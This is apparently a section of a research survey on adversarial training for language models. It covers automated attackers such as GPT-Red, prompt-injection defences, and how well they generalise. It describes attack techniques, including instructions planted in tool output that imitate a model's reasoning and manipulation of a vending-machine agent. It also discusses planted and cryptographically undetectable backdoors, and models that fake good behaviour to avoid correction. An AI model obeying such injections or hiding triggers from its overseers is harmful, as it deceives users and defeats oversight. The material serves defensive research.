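On Qwen2.5-7B, DACE's defender resisted five unfamiliar automated attacks better than the defenders from Self-RedTeam and MAGIC did. The most successful attack, AutoDAN-Turbo, worked 75.00% of the time against the original model, 66.88% against Self-RedTeam, 54.69% against MAGIC and 42.81% against DACE. Yu and colleagues took the figures for the earlier methods from the MAGIC paper and did not rerun those tests.

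Each cell in the grid describes a single message, so the coverage score does not measure attacks spread over a conversation. By the end of training, DACE's store contained attacks from all 120 cells. X-Teaming, which attacks through conversations, still found a working attack against the trained model for 79.1% of harmful requests, using up to ten strategies per request. The figure for the original model was 94.9%, so DACE improved resistance outside the grid but left most requests vulnerable.

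### Sampling attacks from a model of language

A developer can also widen the set of attacks without training an attacker. Hu and colleagues do this with Distributional Adversarial Training, which combines prompts generated by a diffusion model with perturbed embeddings. For each of 100 harmful behaviours, the diffusion model generated 1,000 prompts to fit a harmful reply, and the researchers trained the defender on the 16 most likely to work against it.

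On Qwen2.5-14B, at least one of the tested attacks succeeded on 18% of requests after this training, compared with 75% and 93% after the two other adversarial training methods tested on that model.

Both the number and the choice of prompts mattered. In a separate experiment on Llama 3 8B, increasing the number of prompts per behaviour from 1 to 16 reduced the success rate of diffusion-written attacks from 54% to 22%. The success rate was 22% against a defender trained on the 16 most effective prompts and 61% against one trained on the 16 least effective. Training on a single effective prompt can therefore protect a defender better than training on 16 weak ones.

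Hu and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to train on generated prompts. Let $\ell$ be the loss on a prompt after the worst allowed perturbation of its embeddings. Let $\mathcal{R}_{\text{pop}}$ be the average of this loss over real prompts, and let $\mathcal{R}_{\text{diff}}$ be its average over prompts from the diffusion model. If the size of the loss never exceeds $M$, then:

$$|\mathcal{R}_{\text{pop}}-\mathcal{R}_{\text{diff}}|\le 2M\varepsilon$$

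Here $\varepsilon$ is a limit on the average total variation distance between the real prompts for a harmful reply and the generated ones. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of prompts. For distributions $q$ and $p$, it equals half the sum of $|q(x)-p(x)|$ over all prompts $x$. The two average losses can therefore differ by at most:

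$$\sum_x |\ell(x)|\,|q(x)-p(x)|\;\le\;M\sum_x|q(x)-p(x)|\;=\;2M\,\mathrm{TV}(q,p)$$

Averaging over harmful replies gives the bound. If $M$ is 1 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, the two average losses differ by at most 0.1. But nobody can calculate $\varepsilon$ directly, because that would require knowing the true distribution of prompts.

Even a very small $\varepsilon$ does not limit the worst case. Suppose one kind of rewording makes up one in a thousand real prompts and always defeats the defender, but the diffusion model never generates it. If the diffusion model is otherwise perfect, $\varepsilon$ is 0.001 and the bound is 0.002. The defender's average loss over real prompts can be very low, yet someone who always uses that rewording will succeed every time.

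The loss $\ell$ takes the worst case only over small changes to a given prompt's embeddings, and it is still averaged over prompts. The bound is useful for estimating how a defence will perform on ordinary traffic, but an opponent can choose which prompt to send.

### How GPT-Red searches for attacks

As far as OpenAI knows, its search is the widest of this kind attempted in a published safety project. Wallace and colleagues started GPT-Red from GPT-5.5 and trained it to find prompt injections and jailbreaks. They turned many of OpenAI's existing training tasks into attack exercises. For example, the program pauses when the defender makes a tool call and lets GPT-Red edit the result before the defender reads it. The exercises include web browsing, email, calendars, programming and images.

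GPT-Red can test an attack before submitting it. It writes the attack to a file and sends the file to a query tool, which inserts the text at the permitted place and runs the defender. The tool returns what the defender did, scores from judge models, and often the probabilities the defender gave its words. GPT-Red can then edit the file and try again, or write code that tests many variants at once.

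Wallace and colleagues tested this design with a language model that received no further training. One version made a series of attempts, using earlier results to guide later ones, while the other made the same number of independent attempts. The version with feedback succeeded on more test cases, and its advantage grew with the number of queries.

Each training round starts with a task, a defender, a place to insert the attack and a goal, such as sending private data to an outside address. GPT-Red experiments with the query tool and submits one final attack. Automated checks reject any attack that breaks the rules. The defender then continues its task from the point of the attack. GPT-Red gets a reward if it achieves the goal, and the defender gets one if it ignores the attack and completes the task. The program updates both models based on these rewards.

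Most early attacks were commands for the defender to ignore its previous instructions. Later, GPT-Red learned to plant text in a search result or other tool output that imitated the defender's private reasoning. The defender then treated this text as its own reasoning and carried out the command it contained. Other researchers independently discovered this type of attack at about the same time.

In smaller experiments, Wallace and colleagues trained defenders against three kinds of attacker: a prompted model with fixed weights, the same kind of model with the query tool, and an attacker trained through self-play. The self-play attacker produced the fastest improvement and the most robust defender on held-out prompt injections. Feedback during the attack therefore did not fully replace training the attacker.

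The number of defenders also mattered, because an attacker facing only one often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Wallace and colleagues found that a group of defenders, each resistant to different attacks, encouraged the attacker to look for the weaknesses of the particular model it faced. In an early run with nine fixed defenders, attacks that worked on one model often failed on others. GPT-Red's training resembles PSRO in using several opponents, although it does not search for an equilibrium mix.

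Wallace and colleagues also tried updating only the attacker. The resulting attackers did well against the defender they had trained on but worse against others, and they were more prone to mode collapse. This agrees with Self-RedTeam's comparison, but Wallace and colleagues do not include the data from their experiment.

GPT-Red did well outside its training tasks. In scenarios from a public prompt-injection competition, it succeeded more often against GPT-5.1 than the human competitors had. It also attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising in a simulation, it got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to order a new product worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order.

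### How well GPT-5.6 resisted

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on attacks that GPT-Red had generated. The defenders that Wallace and colleagues list for GPT-Red's own training only go up to GPT-5.5, so GPT-Red was closer to a generator trained beforehand than to an attacker trained alongside GPT-5.6.

GPT-Red succeeded in fewer than 4% of its attempts to attack GPT-5.6 in the competition scenarios, which OpenAI had kept out of training. Its success rate had fallen with each model since GPT-5.3. OpenAI ran the test without the additional safeguards around its products, so the result is a somewhat pessimistic estimate for those products.

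This test used scenarios that were new to GPT-5.6, but the attacker was still GPT-Red, which it had trained against. The inequality for limited attackers shows that such a test can underestimate the worst case, and Yu and colleagues' results show that the difference can be large. GPT-Red's strong results against other models make it unlikely to be a very weak attacker, but they do not show how a different attacker would do against GPT-5.6.

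GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack that people had written for the original competition. One attack was marked as a success, but this was a grading error. However, the competitors had written these attacks for earlier models, so this was a static test. People who could revise their attacks in response to GPT-5.6 might have done better.

On harder tests, which used GPT-Red's strongest attacks, unfamiliar datasets and the held-out software tasks, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks. Some of the apparent failures come from ambiguous tasks and grading errors, which prevent any model from scoring 100% on some tests. These tests also include attacks chosen because they had worked before, so the results do not estimate how often ordinary attacks would succeed.

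The largest reported gain was against planted reasoning in chat messages. GPT-5.1, which had no training against GPT-Red or its predecessors, resisted 5.2% of these attacks, and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. GPT-Red had learned this type of attack, so the result mainly shows that training can correct a serious weakness once an attacker has found it.

All of these figures come from OpenAI, and a new attacker trained by an outside group would provide a stronger check.

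GPT-Red also cannot attempt some realistic attacks. In its prompt-injection exercises, it can change only one tool result or a small set of ordinary files. An attacker who controlled both a web page and an email could split an instruction between them, which GPT-Red has not trained to do. Wallace and colleagues add that it has trained less on images, multi-turn conversations and jailbreaks, and that they plan to expand all three.

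Wallace and colleagues also caution that GPT-Red's higher success rate in the competition scenarios does not make it better than people in general. Those scenarios fix the attack's goal and location. A person can look for a different way into the system, and the researchers accept that people may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red misses.

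## How far a defence generalises beyond its training attacks

The main objection to the argument about limited attackers is that a defender may not need to see every attack. If it learns why a few attacks work, it may resist others that work for the same reason, just as an amateur who understands one cyclic attack in Go can usually handle the rest. Several defences have resisted attacks they never trained on, but this is stronger evidence of generalisation when the test attacks differ more from the training attacks.

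### Distance between training and test

The table lists five kinds of test, roughly from the closest to training to the furthest away.

| Test attacks | What differs from training | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New attacks from the training attacker | Only the individual attacks | GPT-5.6 against the stronger half of GPT-Red's attacks |
| Attacks from the training attacker on new tasks | The tasks as well | GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red in competition scenarios |
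| Attacks from other sources, written in advance | The attack method | RETA against five held-out families of injection |
| Attacks optimised afresh against the finished defence | The attacker, which now responds to the final defence | KataGo against attackers trained after each repair |
| Attacks by people who can revise them | The attacker is human and may try methods no program has used | The AgentDojo competition run by Nasr and colleagues |

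If the attacker model used in training also generates the test attacks, a good result shows that the defender did more than memorise individual attacks, but it is little evidence of how well the defender would handle other attackers.

A test further from the training attacks is not always harder. GPT-5.6 resisted every replayed attack that people had written for earlier models, but Wallace and colleagues report that it was less resistant to GPT-Red's strongest attacks.

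He et al. compared fixed attacks with adaptive ones. Averaged across the defences they tested on Qwen3-4B, the success rate of the best attack rose from 21.7% to 41.8% when the attacker could adapt. Part of that rise may come from the choice of cases, because the fixed attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive attacks on only 40, chosen because the undefended model was vulnerable.

One way to express generalisation as a number is to compare how much training helps against new attacks with how much it helps against familiar ones:

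$$g=\frac{\text{improvement against new attacks}}{\text{improvement against familiar attacks}}$$

$g$ is the fraction of the improvement that carries over. MetaSecAlign lowered a fixed template's success rate by 30 percentage points but the search attack's by only four, so $g$ was about 0.13. The measure is rough, because a defence can slow an attacker down, as MetaSecAlign did, and the attacker can still push the success rate towards 100% with enough attempts.

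### Surface features and general rules

Suppose every injection in training is a blunt command unrelated to the user's task. A defender could learn to ignore blunt commands in retrieved text, or it could learn to take only actions that the user's task requires. Either rule would earn full reward in training, but only the second would protect against an injection that looks like a normal part of the task.

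In *CODEL*, Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026) tested three defences for this difference. They rewrote 48 AgentDojo attacks by hand so that each harmful instruction looked like part of a plausible workflow, with several reasonable tool calls before the harmful one. They kept the attacker's goal, the position of the injection and the tool it targeted the same. One of the defences, TSGuard, is a separate model that checks an agent's actions step by step.

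| Defence | Success of original attacks | Success of rewritten attacks |
|---|---|---|
| MetaSecAlign | 6.2% | 20.8% |
| PIGuard | 14.6% | 33.3% |
| TSGuard | 8.3% | 54.2% |

Against the rewritten attacks, TSGuard was barely better than no defence, so its earlier result had depended heavily on how the attacks looked. MetaSecAlign also got worse but kept much of its protection, which suggests it had learned more than what a typical injection looks like. There were only 48 attacks, and the developers of a competing defence wrote them, but changing only how an attack is delivered is a good way to test what a defence has learned.

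In a prompt injection, the attacker cannot change the user's request, so a rule based on that request could cover injections that nobody has written yet. Let $u$ be the user's request and $o$ the text that the agent retrieves, which an attacker may have altered. Let $P(u)$ be the set of actions that the request permits. The rule requires the agent's action $d(u,o)$ to satisfy:

$$d(u,o)\in P(u)\quad\text{for every } o$$

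An agent that followed this rule exactly would never take an action outside the permitted set $P(u)$, however an attacker worded the injection. It could still use the retrieved text to choose among the permitted actions, which it has to do when the user asks it to answer an email.

However, some of the permitted actions may be harmful. If a user asks the agent to pay the bill in an email, an attacker who changes the account number in that email can redirect the payment while the agent stays within $P(u)$. A vague request, such as "deal with my inbox", permits many more actions. Also, a neural network only approximates the rule, so an attacker can search for text that makes it misjudge what the user asked for. RETA's agent, which checks its actions in this way, sometimes followed instructions it had identified as untrusted.

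Jailbreaks are harder to cover with a rule of this kind, because the attacker is the user who writes the request. The rule then has to depend on the developer's policy and on whether the reply would be harmful. Circuit Breakers attempted something similar, but adaptive attacks defeated it.

### New attacks built from known skills

*Adversarial Déjà Vu* (2025) proposes that new jailbreaks are mostly recombinations of skills found in older ones. He et al. use a similar idea in RETA, where they reward the attacker for covering a range of strategies.

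If attacks combine a limited set of skills, a defender may not need to train on every combination. Suppose there are 20 skills, such as impersonating an authority or hiding a request in code. They form 190 possible pairs and 1,140 possible groups of three, but ten attacks that each use two different skills could cover all 20. A defender that learned to handle each skill in any combination would resist far more attacks than it had seen.

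A defence trained against separate attack skills can still fail against an attack that recombines them. Tramèr and Boneh trained image classifiers against both rotations and pixel changes, but the classifiers were weaker against a mixture of the two. The search attacks that defeated MetaSecAlign also used familiar strategies.

The claim also depends on how broadly researchers define a skill. If "role-play" counts as one skill, almost any jailbreak that uses a character will look familiar, even if the defender has never trained on anything like it. A more informative experiment would leave some skills out of training entirely, and leave out some combinations of the skills it does include. Good results on only the new combinations would support the idea that the defence generalises by recombining skills it has learned, while good results on the missing skills would suggest that it has learned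 a broader rule.

### CoDeL's search for delayed attacks

Yang and colleagues' defence, CoDeL, trains an agent against injections that a search program keeps renewing. The program proposes attacks using GLM-5.2, a language model whose weights stay fixed. It arranges the attacks for each task in a tree, with branches for when the injection appears, what method it uses and exactly what it contains.

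The search gives each branch $v$ a score and follows the highest:

$$\frac{s_v}{n_v}\,\bar\Lambda_v+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln n_u}{n_v}}$$

Here $n_v$ is the number of attacks tried through the branch, $s_v$ is the number that succeeded, and $n_u$ is the number tried through the parent branch. $\bar\Lambda_v$ is the average delay between the injection and the agent's first step towards the attacker's goal, as a share of the run's length. The first term favours attacks that often succeed after a long delay, and the second, weighted by the constant $c$, favours branches the search has rarely tried. As the defender learns to resist attacks from a branch, that branch's success rate falls and the search moves to other branches.

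In each round, the program tries 15 attacks per task, and the developers train the defender on the attacks that worked and on harmless tasks. The defender gains 2 points for recognising and refusing an injection and loses 8 for obeying it. It also gains 1.2 points for advancing the user's task and loses 2.5 for wasting a step, so it cannot do well by abandoning every task. Training lasts at most 12 rounds, takes about 14 hours on eight graphics cards, and costs about $20 in calls to GLM-5.2.

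CoDeL lowered the attack success rate on Qwen2.5-7B from 36.4% to 4.2% on AgentDojo tasks kept out of training, and raised the share of tasks the agent completed safely under attack from 43.2% to 83.1%. A version trained on AgentDojo's fixed attacks instead of attacks found by the search reached an attack success rate of 9.7%, so most of the reduction did not need the search. The success rate of those fixed attacks fell below 5% within three rounds of training, leaving the defender little more to learn from them.

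The more important tests used AutoDojo and ASPI, two sets of attacks that adapt to the defence under test. CoDeL received no further training before either test.

| Defence | AutoDojo attack success | ASPI attack success |
|---|---|---|
| CoDeL | 8.1% | 12.4% |
| MetaSecAlign | 18.9% | 17.5% |

These attacks responded to the finished defence, which made the tests fairly different from training. But AutoDojo and ASPI both build on AgentDojo, the benchmark CoDeL trained on, which brought the tests closer to training. CoDeL's search also started with 20 hand-written attack patterns that summarised existing benchmarks and studies, and some of these patterns may have been similar to those in the tests.

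The comparison included only three defences besides CoDeL, of which MetaSecAlign was the best. Yang and colleagues did not include RETA or SecOPD, a recent training method, although they had compared CoDeL with both on the ordinary AgentDojo test. SecOPD's attack success rate on that test was 4.6%, almost the same as CoDeL's, but its agent completed far fewer tasks. The experiments also used only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The results show that CoDeL generalises usefully within AgentDojo's kind of task, but not how it would perform in a different environment.

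Another test, LatentDojo, is much closer to the training attacks. Its 132 attacks came from CoDeL's own search program, run against a fixed defender. The tested defender had never trained on these attacks, but it had trained on others from the same program. Attacks succeeded least often against CoDeL at every length of delay, which shows that it could handle new attacks from the attacker it trained against.

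### A belief-steering defender

A small experiment on a different kind of defence shows that results can vary even among closely related attackers. In *Playing Along*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to mislead someone trying to extract private information. In one scenario, the attacker knows which division of a company a woman works in and wants to learn her department and team. The defender succeeds if the attacker ends the conversation confident in a wrong answer and having learned nothing true. A careless lie may contradict what the attacker already knows and expose the defence.

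Xiao and colleagues trained a defender, Qwen3-14B, against an attacker based on Gemini 3 Flash. They rewarded one version of the defender for fooling the attacker, another for working out what the attacker already knew, and a third for both. They then changed the attacker's instructions. One new attacker asked the same question from several angles, another was warned about deceptive defenders, and a third also pretended to know things it did not.

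The table gives the percentage of conversations in which the defender fooled an attacker that had some prior knowledge. Higher numbers are better for the defence.

| Defender | Training attacker | Repeated questions | Warned about deception | Bluffing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 13.2% | 15.6% | 16.7% | 19.8% |
| Rewarded for fooling | 34.4% | 33.3% | 40.6% | 45.8% |
| Rewarded for working out prior knowledge | 40.6% | 35.4% | 29.2% | 39.6% |
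| Rewarded for both | 42.4% | 31.2% | 40.6% | 34.4% |

All three trained defenders beat the untrained one against every attacker. The defender rewarded for both aims improved by 29.2 percentage points against its training attacker and by 15.6, 23.9 and 14.6 points against the other three attackers, so its values of $g$ are about 0.53, 0.82 and 0.50. It did best of the three trained defenders against the training attacker, but the one rewarded only for fooling did better against the bluffing attacker. Results against the training attacker therefore did not reliably predict which defence would transfer best.

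The researchers also trained a defender directly against the bluffing attacker, using both rewards. It fooled that attacker 34.4% of the time, the same rate as the corresponding defender that had not been trained against it, so direct training gave no visible advantage in this case.

Each attacker faced a defender in only about 100 of these conversations per evaluation, so differences of a few points could easily be chance. The attackers were versions of one model with different instructions, and none had trained against the final defender. The test therefore covers only attacks close to those used in training.

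### Larger models

A larger model might learn a more general rule from the same attacks. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues tested this in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), using models with about 8 million to 14 billion parameters. Most of the tasks involved classifying text, such as deciding whether an email was spam.

Increasing model size alone did not reliably make models more resistant to attack. On film reviews, an attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, however, increasing the size from 124 million to 6.7 billion parameters made the attack more successful.

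Model size made a clearer difference once adversarial training began. In each round, the researchers trained the models on 1,000 examples, including attacks from GCG, a gradient-based method that added ten tokens to the end of the input. Larger models needed fewer examples to become robust, but their training used more computation in total because each example required more computation to process.

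Howe and colleagues also tested these models on attacks outside their training. Training against GCG gave some protection against BEAST, a weaker method that also adds text at the end, and more of this protection carried over in larger models. But the protection did not carry over to attacks placed at the beginning of the text, whatever the model's size. The models may have learned the position of the attack as well as its form.

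The study also measured the cost of attacking these defences. Let $C_D$ be the computation spent on adversarial training and $C_A$ the computation an attacker needs to reach a success rate of 2%. The measurements roughly followed a relation of the form:

$$C_A\propto C_D^{\,k},\qquad k<1$$

If $k$ were 0.5, for example, a developer who quadrupled the training computation would only double the computation an attacker needs. The attacker therefore had the advantage at every model size tested. But for a given amount of training computation, a larger model could also require more computation to attack. Howe and colleagues suggest that defence might eventually take less computation than attack if developers increase both model size and training computation. That projection concerns known attack methods, and a new method could change it.

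### Longer reasoning

Giving a model more time to reason before it answers might help it recognise unfamiliar attacks. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested this on OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*. More reasoning made the models more robust to a variety of attacks, and in many cases the share of successful attacks approached zero.

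These models had received no adversarial training for the tasks in the study, and the researchers did not adjust the reasoning to the type of attack. The improvement therefore did not depend on an attacker model first finding those attacks for these tasks. But Zaremba and colleagues also report important exceptions, including settings where more reasoning did not help, and describe new attacks that target the reasoning.

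In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found that smaller open models, including versions of DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3, also became more robust when made to reason for longer. But when an attacker could see the intermediate reasoning, longer reasoning made the models less robust.

Suppose each sentence of visible reasoning has a 0.1% chance of revealing a secret, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is about 9.5% after 100 sentences and 63% after 1,000. Longer reasoning may improve the final answer, but it also gives the attacker more text in which to find the secret. A robustness result for hidden reasoning therefore may not apply to a product that displays its reasoning.

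Reasoning may also work best when training has already made the model somewhat robust. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra reasoning helps more when the components of an attacked input are closer to the training data. In its experiments, reasoning produced large gains only when the model was already robust enough, and the gains grew with the starting model's robustness. Differences in model size did not explain the results.

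The proposed explanation is that adversarial training helps a model interpret the parts of an attacked input, and reasoning then lets it apply its security instructions to new combinations of those parts. On this view, longer reasoning extends what the model learned from training attacks but helps less against attacks with unfamiliar parts. This would fit the idea of recombined skills, although it doesn't specify how similar the parts must be to those in the training attacks.

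### What a learner can guarantee

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, studied how much a learner can guarantee when it has no description of the allowed attacks and can only query an attack program. They first assumed a perfect program, which takes a classifier and a labelled example and either returns an allowed change that causes an error or correctly reports that none exists.

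Their simplest learning method queries the program about each training example in turn. Whenever the program returns a successful attack, the method adds the altered example with its correct label and updates the classifier. It repeats this until a full pass through the examples produces no attacks.

The number of corrections depends on the Littlestone dimension of the set of classifiers the learner can choose from. The Littlestone dimension is the largest number of mistakes an opponent can force the best possible learner to make when some classifier in the set is always right. Suppose each classifier answers "yes" above its cut-off and "no" below it, with 1,024 possible cut-offs. A learner that always tries the middle remaining cut-off can rule out about half of them after each mistake, so it makes at most ten mistakes.

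Let $\ell$ be the Littlestone dimension. If some available classifier resists every allowed attack, the method needs a number of training examples $m$ of order:

$$m=O\!\left(\frac{\ell+\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the resulting classifier is then vulnerable on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of new examples drawn from the same source. The method queries the attack program at most about $m\ell$ times. The guarantee covers every allowed attack, including ones the program never returned, because a perfect program fails to find an attack only when none exists.

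Montasser and colleagues also show that such a guarantee is possible only if $\ell$ is finite. If the classifiers are defined by a cut-off that can be any real number, an opponent can keep forcing mistakes forever, because there is always another cut-off between any two. A learner can still learn these classifiers if it knows the allowed attacks in advance, but not if it can only query an attack program. Attack examples alone may therefore not replace knowledge of which attacks are allowed.

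The guarantee is much narrower when the attack program is imperfect, as real ones are. If a classifier survives enough attacks from one program, the learner can keep it and bound its error against future attacks from that program. The proof assumes that some classifier resists the program and that the program does not learn over time, although it may respond to the classifier it is attacking. This guarantee covers only one case in the earlier table, new attacks from the training attacker. Montasser and colleagues point out that a stronger attack program could cause a far higher error rate, and leave open when a guarantee would extend to a different attacker.

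A third result covers defences that keep learning after release. If some available classifier resists the attacker, and the developer corrects the defence after every successful attack, at most $\ell$ attacks succeed, regardless of who attacks. This limit would be enormous for a large neural network. A model with 7 billion parameters of 16 bits each has at most $2^{112\text{ billion}}$ possible settings. A procedure that rules out at least half of the remaining settings after each mistake would make at most 112 billion mistakes, but no computer could carry it out.

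These theorems apply to special learning methods, not to ordinary adversarial training. In 2021, Montasser and colleagues noted that nobody had proved that adversarial training protects against future attacks, even those from the program used in training. They also noted that it had failed to do so in some experiments. A theorem about a different attacker would have to assume some connection between that attacker's attacks and the ones in training.

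### Conditions that favour generalisation and results that would refute it

A defence is more likely to generalise to new attacks when they work for the same reason as the old ones and the defender can identify that reason. In prompt injection, the defender can check its next action against the user's request, which stays the same however the attacker rewords the injection. This check is easier when the request is specific and does not let untrusted text supply important details, such as where to send money.

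The training examples also have to include cases where a superficial rule fails. If the attacks all contain a blunt command, the training data needs some that don't. Harmless documents that contain commands also help, by showing that a command is not enough to identify an attack. Varied attacks, harmless examples and rewards for finishing the user's task can all help, as in CoDeL's training. A larger model or longer reasoning may help the defender apply what it has learned, provided that training has taught it enough about the parts of an attack.

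Researchers can test whether a defence has learned a general rule by rewriting an attack without changing its goal, position or target tool. If the defence has learned the rule, the rewrite should make little difference. TSGuard clearly failed this test. A defender that can recombine known skills should resist new combinations about as well as those in its training. The retrained Go programs did badly on a similar test, losing to new versions of the cyclic attack.

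A stronger test is to train a new attacker against the finished defence, give the same attacker the same computing budget against an undefended model, and compare success rates and the number of attempts needed. A single successful attack would not rule out partial generalisation. But if several new attackers succeeded almost as often and as quickly as they did against the undefended model, that would be strong evidence that the defender had learned little beyond its training attacks.

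## Attacks that cannot be generated, and defences that need not find them

People or programs eventually produced every attack described so far. A model could also have a failure that no feasible search would trigger, even if the searchers knew exactly what they were looking for. Training against a better attacker would not help with such a failure, so a defence would have to work without finding the attack.

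### A trigger that nobody can produce

RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number from a public factoring challenge, the product of two very large primes. Nobody had published its factors by 2019, when the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano used it in an essay on worst-case guarantees. He imagined a model that behaves well until its input contains the two factors and then behaves badly. Evan Hubinger used the example that September in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, crediting Christiano.

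A model can check a proposed pair of factors by multiplying them, but finding the pair is far harder. There are more than $10^{305}$ primes of about the right size, and no known method lets an ordinary computer factor such a number in a practical amount of time. An attacker model with access to the whole network could therefore work out exactly how the trigger operates and still be unable to produce the input. The defender would pass every round of adversarial training, and might misbehave years later if somebody published the factors.

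Hubinger notes that the same problem arises with any condition that is easier to check than to satisfy. A model could even wait for something that may not exist, in which case the attacker could not show that the danger was real. He also mentions the date as a possible trigger, but this is a much weaker obstacle because an attacker can type a future date, provided its search includes dates.

A model that misbehaved at random would be easier to deal with. Suppose it behaves acceptably with the same unknown probability $p$ at every step, independently of the other steps, and that before any testing all values of $p$ are equally likely. After $n$ steps without a failure, the probability density of $p$ is $(n+1)p^n$. The chance of at least one failure in the next $m$ steps is then:

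$$1-\int_0^1 p^m(n+1)p^n\,dp=\frac{m}{n+m+1}$$

After 10 million steps without a failure, the chance of a failure in the next 10,000 is about 0.1%. But this estimate assumes that the steps after release resemble those in training. A model that fails only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048 breaks that assumption, since the factors can appear only after release.

### Undetectable backdoors

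A backdoor, or trojan, is a hidden mechanism that changes a model's behaviour when its input contains a particular trigger. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that a backdoor can have triggers that others cannot feasibly find. They describe a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank can measure the classifier's accuracy on its own records, but a dishonest company could build in a secret way to get any application approved by changing a few minor digits, and sell that service to applicants.

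Their first construction uses digital signatures. The owner of a secret key can compute a signature for any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check it, but nobody without the secret key can feasibly forge one. The company treats part of each input as a message $m$ and the rest as a possible signature $z$. If $h$ is the honest classifier, with outputs $+1$ and $-1$, the backdoored classifier can be:

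$$\tilde h(m,z)=\begin{cases}-h(m,z)&\text{if } z \text{ is a valid signature of } m\\ \;\;\,h(m,z)&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Without the secret key, no efficient algorithm can find a single input on which the two classifiers differ, even if it can read the backdoored network in full. An inspector might notice the signature check, which the construction does not try to hide, but still could not produce an input that passes it. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on this assumption, though nobody has proved it.

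The earlier bound $P(F)\le c\,Q(F)$, which extends a test result from an attacker model to a real opponent, is useless here. If the attacker model guesses 256-bit signatures and only one is valid, $Q(F)$ is about $10^{-77}$, but $P(F)$ is 1 for the owner of the secret key.

The second construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to networks with a single hidden layer whose first set of weights is random and never trained. The dishonest company runs the agreed training program on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Telling these numbers from honest ones would require solving high-dimensional lattice problems that cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers. This backdoor is easier to copy than the first, because the company triggers it by adding the same secret to every input, and anyone who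 sees an input before and after the change can work out the secret. In the first construction, seeing signed inputs does not help anyone forge a new signature, a property that Goldwasser and colleagues call non-replicability.

They also prove that any network can be converted into a slightly larger one that computes the same function and never changes under gradient descent, whatever loss the developer uses. The extra parts correct for a change in any single weight, so every gradient is zero. Adversarial training would leave such a network unchanged even if the attacker had found the trigger. A developer would probably notice that training had no effect, but would then have to replace the network or alter it another way.

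### Triggers planted in language models

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues planted backdoors in language models and then tried to train them away. One model behaved harmfully when its prompt indicated that the year was 2024. The attacks used in adversarial training did not contain this trigger. Training corrected the behaviour those attacks provoked, but the triggered behaviour persisted, and training sometimes strengthened the backdoor.

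Anyone could have typed this trigger, but the attacks used in training missed it because nothing in the search led to it. *Sleeper Agents* therefore shows a gap in coverage, not a cryptographic limit.

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) later reported the same effect in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*. They planted eight keyword triggers in Llama-2-7B and then trained it further on clean text. With some settings, ordinary adversarial training, training with random disturbances and their own latent adversarial training all made the model more likely to give the planted responses. The effect depended on the data and on when training stopped, and other runs weakened the triggers.

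Anthropic researchers had more success with detection. In 2024 they reported that a simple classifier applied to the internal activations of sleeper-agent models could predict almost perfectly when the models would misbehave. They cautioned that a deliberately planted backdoor might be easier to detect this way than a similar tendency that arose by itself.

That caution applies to most of the evidence about triggers. Goldwasser and colleagues assume a malicious trainer, and in the language-model experiments researchers trained the trigger in on purpose. There is no obvious reason for ordinary training to produce a check for the factors of RSA-2048, because the check would never affect the reward. The failures of KataGo and of the language-model defences came from ordinary training or from the defence itself, and attackers did find them.

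Planted triggers could still get into an honest developer's model, for example if outsiders put poisoned text on the web, where developers collect training data. In 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple trigger in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The trigger only made the models produce gibberish, so the result does not show that more complicated behaviour is as easy to plant.

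Hubinger worries about the other route. A model whose aims differ from the developer's might behave well in training to avoid correction, and look for signs that training is over. It could then choose a trigger because the attacker cannot produce it. This requires the model to understand its situation and plan around it, which is a much stronger assumption than poisoned data. Undetectable backdoors prove that a network can contain such a trigger, but not that training is likely to create one.

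### Describing a failure instead of producing it

Relaxed adversarial training, which Christiano proposed and Hubinger developed, lets the attacker describe an input that would make the model fail instead of having to write one. The description might be "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". Hubinger calls such a description a pseudo-input. A judge estimates how the model would behave if it received an input that fits the description, and training penalises the model based on that estimate.

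Some descriptions would be unfair. "An input that makes the model behave badly" fits a failure of any model, including a perfectly safe one for which no such input exists. Christiano's version restricts which descriptions the attacker may use. Hubinger instead weights each description $\alpha$ by how likely it is to come true after release, so the attacker looks for:

$$\max_\alpha\;P(\alpha)\,P(\text{unacceptable behaviour}\mid\alpha)$$

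If the judge thinks there is a 5% chance that the model will see the factors, and a 90% chance that it would then misbehave, the penalty is the product, 0.045. For the unfair description, the chance of misbehaviour given a matching input is 100%, but the chance that the model will see such an input is close to zero if the model is safe.

The method would penalise the failure without anyone factoring the number if four conditions hold. The judge's estimates must be accurate. Whenever the model is dangerous, there must be a description that would convince the judge of the danger, and the attacker must be able to find that description. Training must also be able to reach a model that the judge can recognise as safe.

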